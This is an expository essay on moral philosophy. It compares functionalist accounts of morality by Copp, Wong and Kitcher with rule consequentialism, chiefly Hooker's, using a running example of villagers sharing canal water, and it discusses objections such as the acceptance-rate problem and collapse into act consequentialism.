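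The theory's judgment of a code depends heavily on what the society needs. In the canal example, suppose a household needs 12 sacks of grain a year. Codes B and C both give every household enough, while Code A leaves the 90 downstream households one sack short. If a household needs 13.5 sacks, only B gives everyone enough. If it needs 20, B leaves everyone short, while A and C give enough to only the 10 upstream households. A nutritionist could tell the villagers how much grain a household needs. But if there isn't enough for everyone, the villagers still have to decide for themselves whether to feed ten households properly or spread the shortage.

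Copp argues that a society can meet its own needs only if it enables its members to meet theirs. This is plausible for most members but less so for all, since slaveholding societies have lasted for centuries while denying slaves much of what a person needs. If a society needs only what keeps it going, the best code for some society might permit slavery. If its needs include those of every member, slavery is much harder to defend, but then the standard already assumes a view about whose needs count. That view may be right, but it does not follow from the fact that societies need moral codes.

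### Wong on why several codes can be adequate

Wong also judges codes by how well they perform the function of morality, but he gives more weight to the priorities a society already has. In *Natural Moralities* (2006), he defends "pluralistic relativism", the view that more than one morality is true but that human nature and circumstances rule many out.

In *Moral Relativism and Pluralism*, Wong (2023) begins with an experience he calls moral ambivalence. Two people may share the same values but rank them differently, and one may come to see the other's ranking as reasonable and lose confidence that their own is the only right one. Wong compares traditions that highly value relationships and community with traditions that highly value personal autonomy and rights. He argues that the best explanation of the hardest moral disagreements includes the claim that there is no single true morality.

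Many people who find their opponents reasonable still think them wrong, so moral ambivalence may be less common than Wong supposes. But his case does not have to depend on it. If the facts about human beings rule out some codes but leave several that work, that is some reason to think more than one can be true.

In 2006 Wong held that morality has two functions, to sustain social cooperation and to promote individual flourishing. He now describes the second as promoting "internal motivational coherence", which roughly means that a person's motives work together. A code can perform these functions only if it suits human nature. People have physical and social needs and a need for knowledge. They also need what Wong calls effective agency, the ability to set fairly clear priorities and act on them with a reasonable chance of success. Children develop this ability largely through the people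 who look after them, so Wong argues that an adequate code must support families and allow for special duties to particular people.

#### Why every code needs reciprocity

Wong also argues that every adequate code must include a norm of reciprocity, which requires people to return good for good in some fitting way. Natural selection has given people altruistic motives, but also a strong and persistent self-interest. A code that required people to keep helping others for nothing in return would have to rely on pure altruism, and most people don't have enough of that to keep cooperating. Since Wong thinks self-interest is part of human nature everywhere, he takes this constraint to be universal.

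Societies can still disagree about what counts as a fitting return. Farmers might repay a day's help at harvest with a day's work, and children might repay years of care by looking after their parents in old age. Reciprocity has a smaller role in Wong's theory than in the bargaining theories. He requires a code to include a norm of reciprocity, but he does not restrict all moral duties to people who can return a benefit.

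Mahayana Buddhism challenges this constraint. Its ideal is the Bodhisattva, someone who seeks enlightenment for the sake of all beings. Mahayana Buddhists hold that everyone can overcome self-interest completely through disciplines such as generosity, patience and meditation. They also believe meditation reveals that we are not really separate selves. If they are right, Wong has mistaken a common misunderstanding for a permanent part of human nature. He bases his account of human nature on the sciences but grants that other approaches may be legitimate, which makes it harder for him to dismiss this one.

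He could give a better reply. A moral code has to work for a whole population, and most people will never complete the demanding training needed to become a Bodhisattva, even if all of them could. A code that relied on everyone doing so would probably fail. However, this reply makes the constraint depend on how people usually turn out, so a small community that trained its members exceptionally well might not need it.

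#### Dissenters and overlapping groups

Several codes may satisfy all of Wong's constraints, and he thinks the norms a group accepts then determine what is true for its members. If a household needs 12 sacks, the canal villagers could meet everyone's needs with either Code B or Code C. One valley might live by B because its people care most about equality, and a similar valley might live by C because its people care more about the total harvest. On Wong's view, each code could be true for the valley that accepts it, but a valley would still be wrong to accept a code that left most households hungry.

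This is a problem for people who disagree with their neighbours. Suppose a few Confucian families live in the United States, surrounded by people who put much more weight on individual choice, and both groups' rankings of values satisfy the constraints. If the norms of the surrounding society determine what is true, the families are mistaken simply because they are outnumbered. Wong thinks groups have to set most priorities together, because cooperation would collapse if each person set their own. That gives the families a reason to follow some of their neighbours' rules, but it does not show that the families' values are wrong.

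A fair procedure might help, since the families would at least have had a say. But people don't usually hold their values because a majority voted for them, and losing a vote wouldn't normally convince anyone that family loyalty matters less than they thought.

Wong can reply that these families also belong to the Confucian tradition, and that their judgments are true relative to its norms. But then they belong to two groups whose norms conflict. The norms of their tradition and their country may differ, for example, on whether a daughter ought to give up her career to care for her father. Wong recognises that people belong to many overlapping groups, but *Natural Moralities* does not explain which group's norms prevail. If the answer depends on each person's mixture of loyalties, moral truth comes close to being relative to the individual, which he wants to avoid.

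#### A universalist reading of the same facts

A universalist, who believes in one true morality, can accept nearly everything Wong says about human nature. A single principle may require different rules in different conditions, as with the dry and wet valleys, and may permit more than one arrangement in the same conditions. Wong replies that the universal constraints are not enough to make up a morality, and that a group also needs "local criteria", which express its own priorities among values.

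The universalist can accommodate even this by adding a principle that people should follow whichever adequate code their society has, much as they should drive on whichever side of the road is customary. The two views would then recommend nearly the same conduct, but they would still disagree about whether that principle is itself a moral truth for everyone. Wong would prefer to say that the truth of a moral claim depends partly on the group's norms. But his constraints apply to every group, so his view is more universalist than the word "relativism" suggests.

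### Kitcher on failures of altruism

In *The Ethical Project* (2011), Kitcher connects the function of morality with its history. He sees ethics as a social technology that people invented tens of thousands of years ago and have been modifying ever since.

Kitcher (2012) begins *Précis of The Ethical Project* with psychological altruism. An animal is a psychological altruist if it adjusts its wishes, emotions and intentions to fit those it perceives in another animal, without expecting to benefit later. Chimpanzees and bonobos do this well enough to live in groups, but not smoothly, so they spend a lot of time making peace. Kitcher thinks our ancestors were in the same position, and that ethics began as a remedy for their "altruism failures", the occasions when they ignored what others wanted. J. L. Mackie had similarly argued that people need morality because their sympathies are limited.

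According to Kitcher, people gradually learned to give themselves orders, at first mainly because they feared the consequences of causing trouble. Their earliest rules probably required sharing and forbade starting fights. Trade with another band could then have given them a reason to extend some protections to outsiders. He admits that parts of this history show only how ethics could have developed, because there is too little evidence to say how it did.

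#### Progress before truth

Kitcher defines moral progress without first defining moral truth. He compares ethics with transport, where engineers made progress by fixing problems in existing vehicles, not by getting closer to a perfect vehicle. Their solutions created new problems, such as traffic, which led to signals and driver training. In his account, ethics similarly progresses when it performs its functions more thoroughly and efficiently, including functions that arose along the way.

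Kitcher defines moral truth in terms of progress. "Lying is wrong" is true if people adopted the rule against lying as part of a progressive change and would keep it through an indefinite series of further progressive changes. He thinks vague generalisations about honesty and violence will probably pass this test. If neither a claim nor its negation passes, neither is true, and two traditions could keep making progress forever without agreeing.

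Kitcher uses the case of John Woolman, an eighteenth-century Quaker, to argue that progress does not come from discovering moral facts. Woolman's employer asked him to draw up a contract for the sale of an enslaved woman. He did it, felt uneasy, and then spent years arguing against slavery. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays by noticing a screen glow, but Kitcher finds nothing comparable in Woolman's journal. Many other people had drawn up such contracts and felt nothing, and Woolman had no guarantee that his unease was a moral insight. He became confident only after long discussion. Kitcher thinks Woolman's achievement was to start a conversation in which people eventually recognised that they had been ignoring the wishes of enslaved people.

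#### When functions conflict

Progress is easy to recognise when a change improves one function and harms no other. But functions can conflict, as speed and safety do in transport. Kitcher argues that early ethics treated the members of a band as equals and tried to satisfy everyone's basic needs. Pressure to produce more then led people to divide their labour into special roles. They came to want lives in which they could develop their talents, so ethics acquired the further function of expanding what people could do and become. Pursuing that function made people less equal, which interfered with the original one.

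Kitcher rejects both the view that a change is progressive only if no function suffers and the view that an improvement in any function is enough. He proposes re-emphasizing the original function by pursuing an equal opportunity for everyone to have a worthwhile life. He also describes an ideal conversation in which all human beings take part, have accurate information, and adjust their preferences in response to those of others. He offers all of this as a proposal for other people to discuss, since he denies that anyone is an expert on how to weigh functions.

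### The 2012 debate about Kitcher's theory

In 2012 the journal *Analyse & Kritik* published a symposium on the book. Several contributors argued that Kitcher had relied on moral assumptions without acknowledging them.

#### Peace without altruism

Buchanan (2012), in *The Open-ended Normativity of the Ethical*, argues that Kitcher confuses avoiding the social harm caused by altruism failures with remedying the failures themselves. Suppose the upstream households on the canal hire guards to stop the downstream households from protesting about the water. The fighting ends, but the altruism failure remains, because the upstream households are no more responsive than before to what their neighbours want.

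Kitcher does not count rule by a repressive elite as progress because he thinks it treats only the symptoms. Buchanan asks why treating the symptoms isn't enough. On Kitcher's account, early bands needed every adult's help, and anyone could threaten to stop cooperating, so people could keep the peace only by responding to everyone's wishes. Once a few people had enough power to suppress complaints, they could have peace without doing so. If the function of ethics is to avoid social conflict, repression may serve that function well. If the function is to acknowledge everyone's wishes for their own sake, Kitcher seems to be starting with a moral commitment, although he set out to explain how morality arose from something else.

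Kitcher (2012), in *Afterthoughts. Reply to Comments*, compares limited altruism to a parasitic infection because both have so many effects that people have to deal with them at the source. He denies that this assumes any moral view, such as that everyone's desires deserve equal weight. In his account, Paleolithic people had to attend to every member of the band because, as a matter of fact, nothing else would have worked.

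This reply shows that Kitcher can identify an altruism failure without making a moral judgment, but it does not give the upstream households a reason to dismiss their guards. Doctors treat an infection for the patient's sake, and it is unclear who the patient is here. If the patient is the whole valley, the guards have not cured it, because the downstream households are still short of water. But then we are already counting those households' frustration as a problem, even when it troubles nobody upstream. That standard is reasonable, but the facts about Paleolithic bands do not establish it for people who can now safely ignore one another.

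Buchanan raises a similar doubt about Kitcher's hope for a morality that takes everyone in the world seriously. He points out that the richest people have been very good at protecting themselves from the harms of inequality. He also thinks moral reasoning, which the book hardly discusses, must have helped produce the idea that people have human rights whether or not they can help or threaten anyone. Kitcher accepts that he left out how people reason with one another about norms, and suggests adding requirements on reasoning to his ideal conversation. Better reasoning could expose inconsistencies in the upstream households' views, but it might not change their minds if their views were consistent.

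#### Coherence and continuity

In *Deus Ex Machina*, O'Connor, Fulton and colleagues like the idea that progress means improving on what we have, but they do not think it can tell us what to do when functions conflict. Kitcher tries to resolve such conflicts by looking for a set of proposals that fit together and continue the project our ancestors began. He argues that people in his ideal conversation would probably endorse equal opportunity for a worthwhile life. He thinks anyone who wanted to favour a privileged few would find it very hard to come up with the method they would need for continuing ethics on that basis, and the rule they would need for deciding who was privileged.

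O'Connor and colleagues reply that coherence is easy to achieve, since plenty of crude and harsh codes are coherent. Continuity with past ethics rules out many more codes, but they regard it as a practical necessity. We have to start from our existing practices, but this does not show that we should value keeping them. They also point out that we would consider the abolition of slavery progressive even if it had made ethics less coherent and broken sharply with the past. Coherence and continuity may identify Kitcher's moral stance, but they do not justify it.

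Kitcher thinks this criticism assumes that he is trying to derive ethics from facts alone. People always have some moral commitments already, and they need a good way to revise them when they learn something new. He compares them with sailors who have to rebuild their ship at sea, an image from the philosopher Otto Neurath. He also compares moral change with chemists' move from the theory of phlogiston, a substance supposed to escape from burning things, to Antoine Lavoisier's chemistry. The chemists decided by judging which problems were most urgent and by drawing analogies, and nobody can reduce that reasoning to a formal rule.

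This realistically describes how people revise their moral views, but it helps only if they already share enough commitments. Chemists on both sides had to explain the same experiments, whereas a believer in caste can accept Kitcher's whole history of ethics and still prefer a hierarchy. Caste also supplies the rule Kitcher thinks would be hard to find, because it decides by birth who is privileged. The history does not settle the disagreement, since a function is not more important because it came first.

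The original function of ethics is also uncertain. Braddock and Rosenberg (2012), in *Reconstruction in Moral Philosophy?*, argue that early humans needed norms for language, toolmaking and shared child care long before 50,000 years ago, which they take to be Kitcher's date for the start of ethics. Kitcher answers that he meant 50,000 years as a minimum, and that altruism failures were part of all these problems because they limited how well people could work together.

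His answer makes "altruism failure" a very broad term. O'Connor and colleagues note that he even suggests in the book that neglecting one's talents could be an altruism failure, because it may harm the group. But developing talents is supposed to be the function that conflicts with the original one. If neglecting them is also an altruism failure, people on both sides of the conflict can claim to be carrying out the original function.

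#### Whether "function" is a moral term

In *The Ethical Project. A Dialogue*, Mantzavinos (2012) imagines a conversation between Kitcher and a student. The student complains that the notion of function is "crypto-normative", meaning that it looks purely descriptive but brings in unstated values.

Kitcher replies that functions arise from problems, and that we can identify those problems by ordinary observation and reasoning. The tensions of early social life would have interfered with the desires of almost any human being, whatever those desires were. He doesn't mind if people call this normative, in the sense that it is normal for human beings to have 23 pairs of chromosomes. Scientists can establish that without any special insight into values.

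This is a good reply when a problem is as general as constant fighting. Nearly everyone is better off without it, so people with very different values can agree that a code which reduces it is an improvement. The reply is much less helpful when functions conflict. Some people would gain from more equality and others from more freedom to develop exceptional talents, and knowing what human beings normally want won't settle how much of one to give up for the other. Like Hume's defence of property, Kitcher's notion of function provides a reason to have some code but little help in choosing between two codes that both keep the peace.

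The student in Mantzavinos's dialogue also objects that Kitcher leaves ethics to an ideal conversation while recommending particular outcomes, such as rich people giving up luxuries to help the poor. Kitcher does not contradict himself if he is only making suggestions for the participants to consider. But the student wonders what authority those suggestions have, and how Kitcher can call the results progress. Kitcher concedes that he cannot fully justify his proposals until other people have considered and endorsed them. He claims only that it is reasonable to put them forward.

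### Why a society's needs should move anyone

The upstream farmer who would get more grain with no code than under Code C can ask each of these theorists why the valley's needs should matter.

Copp would separate two questions the farmer might be asking. If the farmer is asking what gives morality its authority, Copp would answer that a moral code has authority because it enables people to live together and meet their needs, and that nothing more is required. If the farmer is asking whether it is rational to be moral, Copp would treat that as a separate question about how morality relates to rationality, because he does not think morality's authority depends on the answer. He admits that this statement of his position is "dogmatic and oversimplified". The farmer can still accept that Code C has moral standing and ask why that should outweigh five sacks of grain. Rules of etiquette also have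 their own kind of standing in Copp's theory, but people reasonably ignore them when following them is too burdensome.

Wong allows that the farmer may be rational. Human beings in general must be able to act on moral reasons, or no moral code could serve its purpose, but a particular person may not be moved by them. Wong adds that some ways of flourishing include a commitment to morality, though others do not. That point may persuade a farmer who values friendships with people downstream. A farmer who cares only about grain would be much like Foot's unjust person, who acts wrongly but may have no reason to stop.

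Kitcher would answer a farmer who objects only to Code C by inviting them to join the conversation and propose something better. If the farmer rejects ethics altogether, he would remind them that it freed our ancestors from a tense and limited way of life, and ask what they would put in its place. O'Connor and colleagues find this unconvincing. They think one of Nietzsche's "free spirits", who want to escape from morality, might welcome a leap into an unknown form of life, and that Hume's sensible knave would shrug.

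The knave, a free rider who relies on others to keep the moral code, is the harder case for Kitcher. Kitcher can show that everyone would be much worse off if people abandoned the code, but the knave already knows this and wants them to keep it.

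## Choosing the code with the best effects for everyone

A society could keep the peace and meet its members' basic needs under many different codes. Rule consequentialists choose the one they think would do the most good, counting everyone's good impartially. George Berkeley was arguably the first rule consequentialist, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In 1712 he wrote that "the rule is framed with respect to the good of mankind". He thought people should follow the rule in daily life, without asking each time what would do the most good.

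Nobody has a veto under this standard. In a bargain like Gauthier's, the upstream households on the canal could refuse Code C if it left them below their fallback. A rule consequentialist who only adds up sacks of grain would still choose C.

### The procedure

In outline, a rule consequentialist would:

1. List the codes that a society could teach.
2. Estimate the expected value of each, weighting its possible effects by their probability.
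3. Subtract the cost of teaching the code to a new generation.
4. Choose the code with the highest remaining value.

An act is then wrong if the chosen code forbids it.

Hooker gives an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy in which the third step changes the result. A simple, undemanding code would be worth *n* once people had accepted it, and a more complicated, demanding one would be worth *n* + 5. Teaching the simple code subtracts 1 from its value and teaching the demanding one subtracts 7, which leaves *n* − 1 and *n* − 2. The simple code is therefore better overall, although people would be better off with the demanding one if teaching it subtracted nothing. If teaching the demanding code subtracted only 5, it would be better by 1.

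Something similar could happen on the canal. Code B gives every household an equal harvest, which is easy to explain to a child. Code C gives upstream households nearly twice as much as downstream ones and produces only 20 more sacks in total than B. If teaching C used up over 20 more of the valley's sacks each year than teaching B, B would be the better choice.

In *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*, Hooker measures value by well-being and gives some extra weight to the worst off. Rule utilitarians give equal weight to everyone's well-being, and Hooker considers the choice between the two unresolved.

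Hooker uses expected value because it would be ridiculous to blame people for breaking rules whose advantages nobody could have foreseen. He imagines a society that relaxes its rules about sex, after which a terrible disease unexpectedly spreads. The old rules would have had better results, but nobody could have known that. If two codes have the same expected value, he chooses the one closer to conventional morality, because social changes often have unexpected effects, which usually seem to be bad.

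Some critics doubt that anyone can estimate the effects of a whole code. Even with perfect forecasts, we would still have to decide whose acceptance of the code to imagine and which burdens to count.

### Compliance, acceptance and teaching

Early rule consequentialists, including Richard Brandt in 1959, ranked rules by the effects of people complying with them. This leaves out some of the good that rules do. Villagers who know that their neighbours accept a rule against theft can leave their tools in the fields without worrying, even if nobody would have stolen the tools without the rule.

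Ranking codes by the effects of compliance also leaves out some of the harm. Suppose the only rule is "always do whatever is best for everyone". To comply perfectly, people would have to care as much about strangers as about their own children. Hooker doubts that anyone could make people care that much. The only way to make them impartial might be to weaken their love for their families and friends, and he thinks a world where everyone cared equally but weakly about everyone would be apathetic. Rule consequentialists therefore began to rank codes by the effects of people accepting them, which include people's feelings and expectations as well as their acts.

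Accepting a rule in this sense means making it part of one's conscience. *Internalizing rules* (Paulson, 2024) describes this as a process in which self-instruction gradually replaces a teacher. Young children repeat an adult's instructions aloud, and later say them silently to themselves. Eventually they see what to do without thinking about the rule. On this account, complicated codes take more effort to internalize because people must practice each extra rule before they can apply it without reminding themselves.

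#### How many people accept the code

If everyone accepted and obeyed the rules against theft and violence, teaching rules about punishment would take effort and do little or no good. The best code for that world would therefore have no such rules, which would make it a bad code for a world with thieves. For this reason Hooker, following Brandt, imagines a code that about 90 per cent of each new generation accepts. He wants a figure close enough to 100 per cent to preserve the idea that moral rules are for everyone, but low enough to leave plenty of need for rules about punishment.

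Michael Ridge objects that 90 per cent is arbitrary. *Variable versus Fixed-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism* (2007) presents his challenge as asking why the figure should not be 99, 75 or 25 per cent. Ridge's "variable-rate" version of rule-utilitarianism takes the average expected value of a code across every level of acceptance from 0 to 100 per cent.

The two methods can yield different codes. Let *a* be the proportion of people who accept a code. Suppose the first code does good only when two people who both accept it deal with each other, so its value is 100*a*². Each person who accepts the second code does some good whatever the others do, so its value is 80*a*.

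| | First code | Second code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value at 90 per cent acceptance | 81 | 72 |
| Average value from 0 to 100 per cent | about 33 | 40 |

Hooker's method selects the first code and Ridge's selects the second, even though the first does more good whenever over 80 per cent of people accept it. Ridge avoids choosing a single acceptance rate, but he has to give 5 per cent acceptance as much weight as 90 per cent. That seems odd for a society that expects to teach its code to nearly everyone.

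Even a precise acceptance rate doesn't settle a code's effects because, as Holly Smith points out, they also depend on what everyone else accepts. If 90 per cent of people accept a code and the other 10 per cent live by a very similar one, there will be few conflicts, but if the others live by codes that clash with it, the society will need much more enforcement. In *Solving Rule-Consequentialism's Acceptance Rate Problem*, Timothy Miller (2016) finds difficulties with several recent proposals, including Ridge's, all of which stipulate uniform acceptance rates.

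Dale Miller (2020), in *Moral Education and Rule Consequentialism*, proposes choosing the code that would be best to teach everyone. Some pupils will misunderstand the rules and others will not care about them, but we can include this when estimating the code's effects. A code that everyone learns is also public, which fits the common view that moral rules should not be secret.

This is an improvement in one way, because it allows that a good code may attract more followers than a bad one. But we still have to decide how much teaching to assume. A society that spends ten years on moral education can manage a more complicated code than one that spends two. Tobia, in *Rule-Consequentialism’s Assumptions*, sees the acceptance rate as part of a broader problem that includes what to assume about how people teach and enforce the rules. Sauchelli (2024), in *Acceptance based or teaching based rule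 consequentialism*, concludes that the teaching versions are no better than the acceptance versions.

### One code for everyone, or one for each society

It is harder to teach racial equality to people who grew up believing in white supremacy than to people who didn't. Hooker leaves out this added difficulty. He imagines teaching each code to children who have not yet learned any morality, so that the theory will yield the same code for 1960s Michigan as for 1960s Mississippi.

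If he counted it, a racist code could win where racism was already well established. Suppose, using invented figures, that an egalitarian code would be worth 100 once people accepted it and a racist code would be worth 60, but that getting people to give up racist attitudes would lower the egalitarian code's score by 10 in Michigan and 50 in Mississippi. The egalitarian code would then win in Michigan with 90, but the racist code would win in Mississippi, where the egalitarian code would score only 50.

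Hooker argues that rule consequentialists should not let a code gain an advantage from moral ideas that their own theory does not support. He applies this to all existing moral attitudes, so he does not have to decide in advance which are mistaken. But the distress and conflict of unlearning a morality are real effects, and anyone who claims to judge codes only by their effects needs a reason to ignore them. Hooker's reason depends partly on a moral aim that most people share, which is for the theory to condemn racism everywhere.

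Hooker's theory also faces a practical difficulty, which he credits to John Andrews, Robert Ehman and Andrew Moore. Someone has to teach the ideal code to children. If the teachers already accept it, we need to explain how they came to do so. If they don't, their own moral beliefs will conflict with what they teach, and the burdens that Hooker excluded will return. His rule for breaking ties also gives existing morality some influence. If two codes had equal expected value, Michigan and Mississippi might each have to choose whichever was closer to its own conventions.

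#### The case for separate codes

Kahn (2012) defends "Relative" rule consequentialism, on which different groups or individuals can have different ideal codes. He argues that it better fits our convictions, because it seems wrong to insist on one code if having several would help some people and harm nobody. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dale Miller and Timothy Miller have also argued that rule consequentialism should allow codes to vary between societies.

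Jenkins (2014), in *On Good People*, develops the point with a rule about charity. If a code requires everyone to give away 10 per cent of their income, poor people will suffer. A better code would require this only of people at least moderately well off. But then poor people have to learn a rule that does not apply to them. If they had their own code without that rule, they could use the effort they saved to learn something more useful. This would make some people better off and nobody worse off.

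In a real society, separate codes for rich and poor would be awkward to teach, might reinforce a caste system, and would leave people who became rich with the wrong code. Jenkins replies by imagining two populations on distant planets that never meet. This shows that separate codes could be best in principle, but it has little bearing on Michigan and Mississippi, whose residents trade with each other and vote in the same national elections. Hooker also worries that giving each group its own code leads towards giving each individual one, and people would then no longer share a morality.

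Jenkins finds Hooker inconsistent, because Hooker allows the best code to change between generations when new problems arise or human nature changes. If global warming could justify a new code for our grandchildren, a society that already faces unusual problems might seem to deserve its own too. Hooker can often answer that a single code can include conditional rules, such as one requiring people to ration water in dry valleys but not in wet ones. But conditional rules take effort to learn, so this answer is weakest for societies that differ in many ways and have little contact with each other.

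Both sides assume a universal standard, but Hooker thinks that one code also holds for everyone, while Kahn and Jenkins let the code vary between societies. So on their view, as on Copp's, a society can be mistaken about which code is right for it. If a society also counted the burden of unlearning its present morality, that morality would help to determine which code was right, and the theory would be closer to ordinary moral relativism.

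Someone can accept the relative version if they only doubt that one code suits every society. But anyone who denies that there is moral truth independent of what people accept can ask both sides why impartial well-being is the right measure.

### Three arguments for the theory

#### Starting from good consequences

Perhaps the simplest argument for rule consequentialism is that the point of morality is to produce good consequences, and that people produce better ones by following good rules than by calculating the effects of each act. They often lack the information or time to calculate well, and they tend to favour themselves. Hooker notes that most people believe the political party that would benefit them most would also be best for the country. If everyone calculated, we might also find it hard to trust one another to keep promises.

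Hooker finds three weaknesses in this argument. Accepting rule consequentialism might not have the best consequences, though he thinks there is a very good case that it would. The argument also assumes that morality is about producing the best consequences, which many people question. And a theory that would be useful to believe might still be false.

A person who doubts moral truth may not mind the last of these, since they might only want a useful code. But they still have to explain why they want the best consequences for everyone and not just for themselves or their own group. The argument starts with the moral premise that everyone's interests count.

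#### Agreement under fair conditions

Another approach is to ask which code people would agree to under fair conditions. The economist John Harsanyi imagined people choosing behind a veil of ignorance. Suppose you have to choose a code for the canal without knowing which of the hundred households is yours, and you have an equal chance of being any of them. Your expected harvest is the total divided by 100:

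- No code: 7.5 sacks
- Code A: 13.9 sacks
- Code B: 14.0 sacks
- Code C: 14.2 sacks

If sacks measure well-being, a self-interested person who wants the highest expected well-being will choose C, just as an impartial rule utilitarian would. Harsanyi thus derives an impartial choice without assuming that the person cares about anyone else's harvest.

However, the impartiality comes from the veil. An upstream farmer knows where the farm is, and can ask why it matters what they would have chosen if they had not known. The natural answer is a moral one, that it would be unfair to choose a code to suit one's own position. Harsanyi also has to assume that people behind the veil would maximise their expected well-being, because someone who wanted above all to avoid the worst possible harvest would choose Code B.

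Brandt allowed the choosers to know more. He imagined people who were fully informed about how each code would affect everyone, had normal concerns for themselves and others, and had roughly equal bargaining power. The upstream households have much more bargaining power than their neighbours, because they can take the water first. Brandt removes this advantage, and he needs a reason to do so. If the reason is that power should not determine what is right, he has introduced a moral premise before the bargaining starts.

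Derek Parfit, in *On What Matters* (2011), looked for rules that everyone has personal or impartial reasons to choose. The upstream farmer has a personal reason to prefer Code A, which would bring in 40 sacks, and an impartial reason to choose whichever code would be best for everyone. If impartial reasons are always sufficient, even when personal reasons oppose them, everyone has sufficient reason to choose the code with the best effects.

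Because Parfit's premise is about "sufficient" reasons, it implies that it would be rational for the farmer to choose the best code, but does not by itself imply that it would be irrational to choose A. A farmer who thinks reasons come only from a person's own desires will reject the premise. Even if Parfit's argument needs no premise about right and wrong, it does need one about what people have reason to do, and a sceptic can doubt that just as easily.

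#### Fit with considered judgments

Hooker's preferred argument openly uses moral premises. It relies on reflective equilibrium, the state people reach by adjusting their general principles and particular moral judgments until they fit together. He thinks some judgments, such as that torturing people for fun is wrong, are more secure than any theory that conflicts with them.

Hooker argues that rule consequentialism fits these judgments better than its rivals do. It forbids murder even when a murder would do slightly more good than harm. It requires people to help those in greater need, but only until their total sacrifice over time becomes significant. In an example Hooker adapts from Tim Mulgan, you can press one button to save 50 people from terrible pain or another to save 49, and neither requires any sacrifice from you. A rival theory that requires only "good enough" results would presumably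 let you save 49, and most of us are confident that this would be wrong.

A list of basic duties, such as the one W. D. Ross defended, may fit our judgments as well as rule consequentialism does. Hooker replies that rule consequentialism also identifies a single principle behind the duties and gives them an impartial justification.

How persuasive this is depends on the moral beliefs a person starts with. Someone who believes in caste may be as confident that people have different duties by birth as Hooker is that morality should be impartial. If they adjusted their beliefs until they fitted together, they might end up with a defence of caste. Learning more about the effects of caste might change their mind, but need not. Hooker accepts that a theory can fit our moral beliefs and still be false, since those beliefs may be mistaken. He claims only that a theory which fits them badly is harder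 to justify to us.

The argument does not require moral realism, since an expressivist can use the same method to work out which attitudes they can hold together. But there is some tension in Hooker's position, because he wants a code that applies to everyone and defends it by appealing to convictions that not everyone has.

Susan Wolf (2016) and Copp (2020) suggest that we might instead arrive at rule consequentialism if morality is a social practice with a particular function. Hooker replies that we have to test the claim about function like any other part of the theory, by asking whether it fits our considered moral judgments.

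His reply is convincing as long as the claim about function is supposed to establish what is right. Anthropologists might establish, without consulting anyone's moral judgments, that moral codes make cooperation possible. But codes also do many other things, including keeping some people in power. The claim that cooperation is the function that gives a code its authority goes beyond anthropology, and it is hard to see how to defend it without some judgment about what matters.

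### Objections to following the best code

#### Collapse into act consequentialism

Suppose the best code forbids opening the canal gates at night, but an upstream farmer who opened one tonight would add a sack to the valley's total harvest. Critics argue that the code would do more good with an exception for cases like this. The same reasoning applies whenever breaking a rule would do more good than keeping it. Once the code includes all these exceptions, it requires exactly what act consequentialism requires, and the rules are pointless.

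This would follow if people applied every exception perfectly. But a farmer who may open the gate "whenever this increases the total harvest" will be tempted to think that it usually does. Suppose the farmer opens it three times, adding 1 sack to the total once and losing 2 sacks each of the other times. The exception then reduces the total harvest by 3 sacks. The downstream households will also trust the rule less, and may pay for guards. Children would have to learn a long list of exceptions. Hooker concludes that the best code would limit the number and complexity of its rules, so it would sometimes forbid the act that would do the most good.

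#### Incoherence

Critics then ask why anyone who cares about good consequences would keep a rule when breaking it would clearly do more good. According to *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism*, almost nobody has stated this objection precisely enough. Roughly, critics charge that rule consequentialists are committed to maximising the good but also forbid people to do it.

Hooker denies that they have the first commitment. He describes Sue, whose basic moral aim is to act in impartially defensible ways. She believes that following impartially justified rules is defensible, and that rule consequentialism gives the best account of which rules are justified. So she can keep a promise without contradicting herself, even when breaking it would do slightly more good.

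Sue is consistent, and her defence works well for people who accept rule consequentialism because it fits their moral judgments, but much less well for those who accept it because they think morality is about producing the best consequences. They seem to have the commitment that Sue lacks. People who judge moral codes by their effects because they distrust moral judgments may therefore be the most vulnerable to this objection.

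#### Rule worship

A related worry is that rule consequentialists would keep a rule even when this led to disaster. Hooker replies that the best code would include a rule telling people to break other rules when necessary to prevent disasters. For example, you should take someone's car without permission if that is the only way to stop a nuclear accident. The theory still differs from act consequentialism because the disaster rule applies only when a great deal is at stake, so gaining one extra sack of grain would not justify breaking a rule.

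It is hard to say exactly what counts as a disaster. Hooker thinks a disaster must be larger to justify stealing than to justify breaking a small promise, and much larger to justify seriously injuring an innocent person. In *Reasons for Rule Consequentialists*, Woodard (2022) considers a series of cases in which you can prevent a harm only by missing a friend's birthday celebration that you promised to attend. The harm ranges from tiny in the first case, where you should keep the promise, to disastrous in the last, where you should break it. It is unclear where in the series the answer changes.

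Woodard argues that you have the same kind of reason to prevent the harm in every case, and that the disaster rule only identifies the cases in which this reason outweighs the promise. That seems right. The rule is vague about which cases these are, but that is not much of an objection, since our ordinary judgments about promises are vague about the same thing.

#### Ideal worlds

The best code for a world where nearly everyone accepts it may be a bad guide in a world where few people do. Parfit gave the example of pacifism. If everyone accepted the rule "never use violence", there would be no wars or assaults, so a theory that imagines universal acceptance might require us to be pacifists even when others attack us. Hooker's assumption of 90 per cent acceptance helps because the other tenth could attack people who would not defend themselves, and the best code would have to take this into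 account.

Hooker describes a harder case, in which ten people have fallen from a ship and ten others on deck could each easily throw a lifejacket. If everyone accepted the best code, each person on deck would throw one and all ten would survive. But if you throw one and see that nobody else is helping, you should obviously keep throwing, and the disaster rule can explain why.

The disaster rule does not help when the stakes are lower. Suppose the best code for a fishing village requires small nets, because fish stocks would collapse if everyone used large ones. If everyone else used small nets, one villager could use a large net without depleting the stocks and spend the extra income on the village. Act consequentialists would recommend the large net. Some people will disagree because the villager relies on others' restraint, but using the large net is not obviously wrong.

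Rule consequentialists already accept that following the best code sometimes has worse results, so critics need to do more than point this out. In *Some Question-Begging Objections to Rule Consequentialism*, Perl distinguishes two kinds of ideal-world objection and argues that one begs the question. The lifejacket and fishing net examples are more troubling if we also think that the person in them ought to break the code.

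A recent hybrid of act and rule consequentialism tries to explain when people should break the code. On this theory, the right act is the one with the best outcome from the agent's own point of view. More well-being always makes an outcome better, and so does the agent's acting from a virtue. A trait is a virtue only if it is desirable in the world as it is and would also do good if other people shared it. The best code therefore affects what is right by helping to determine which traits are virtues.

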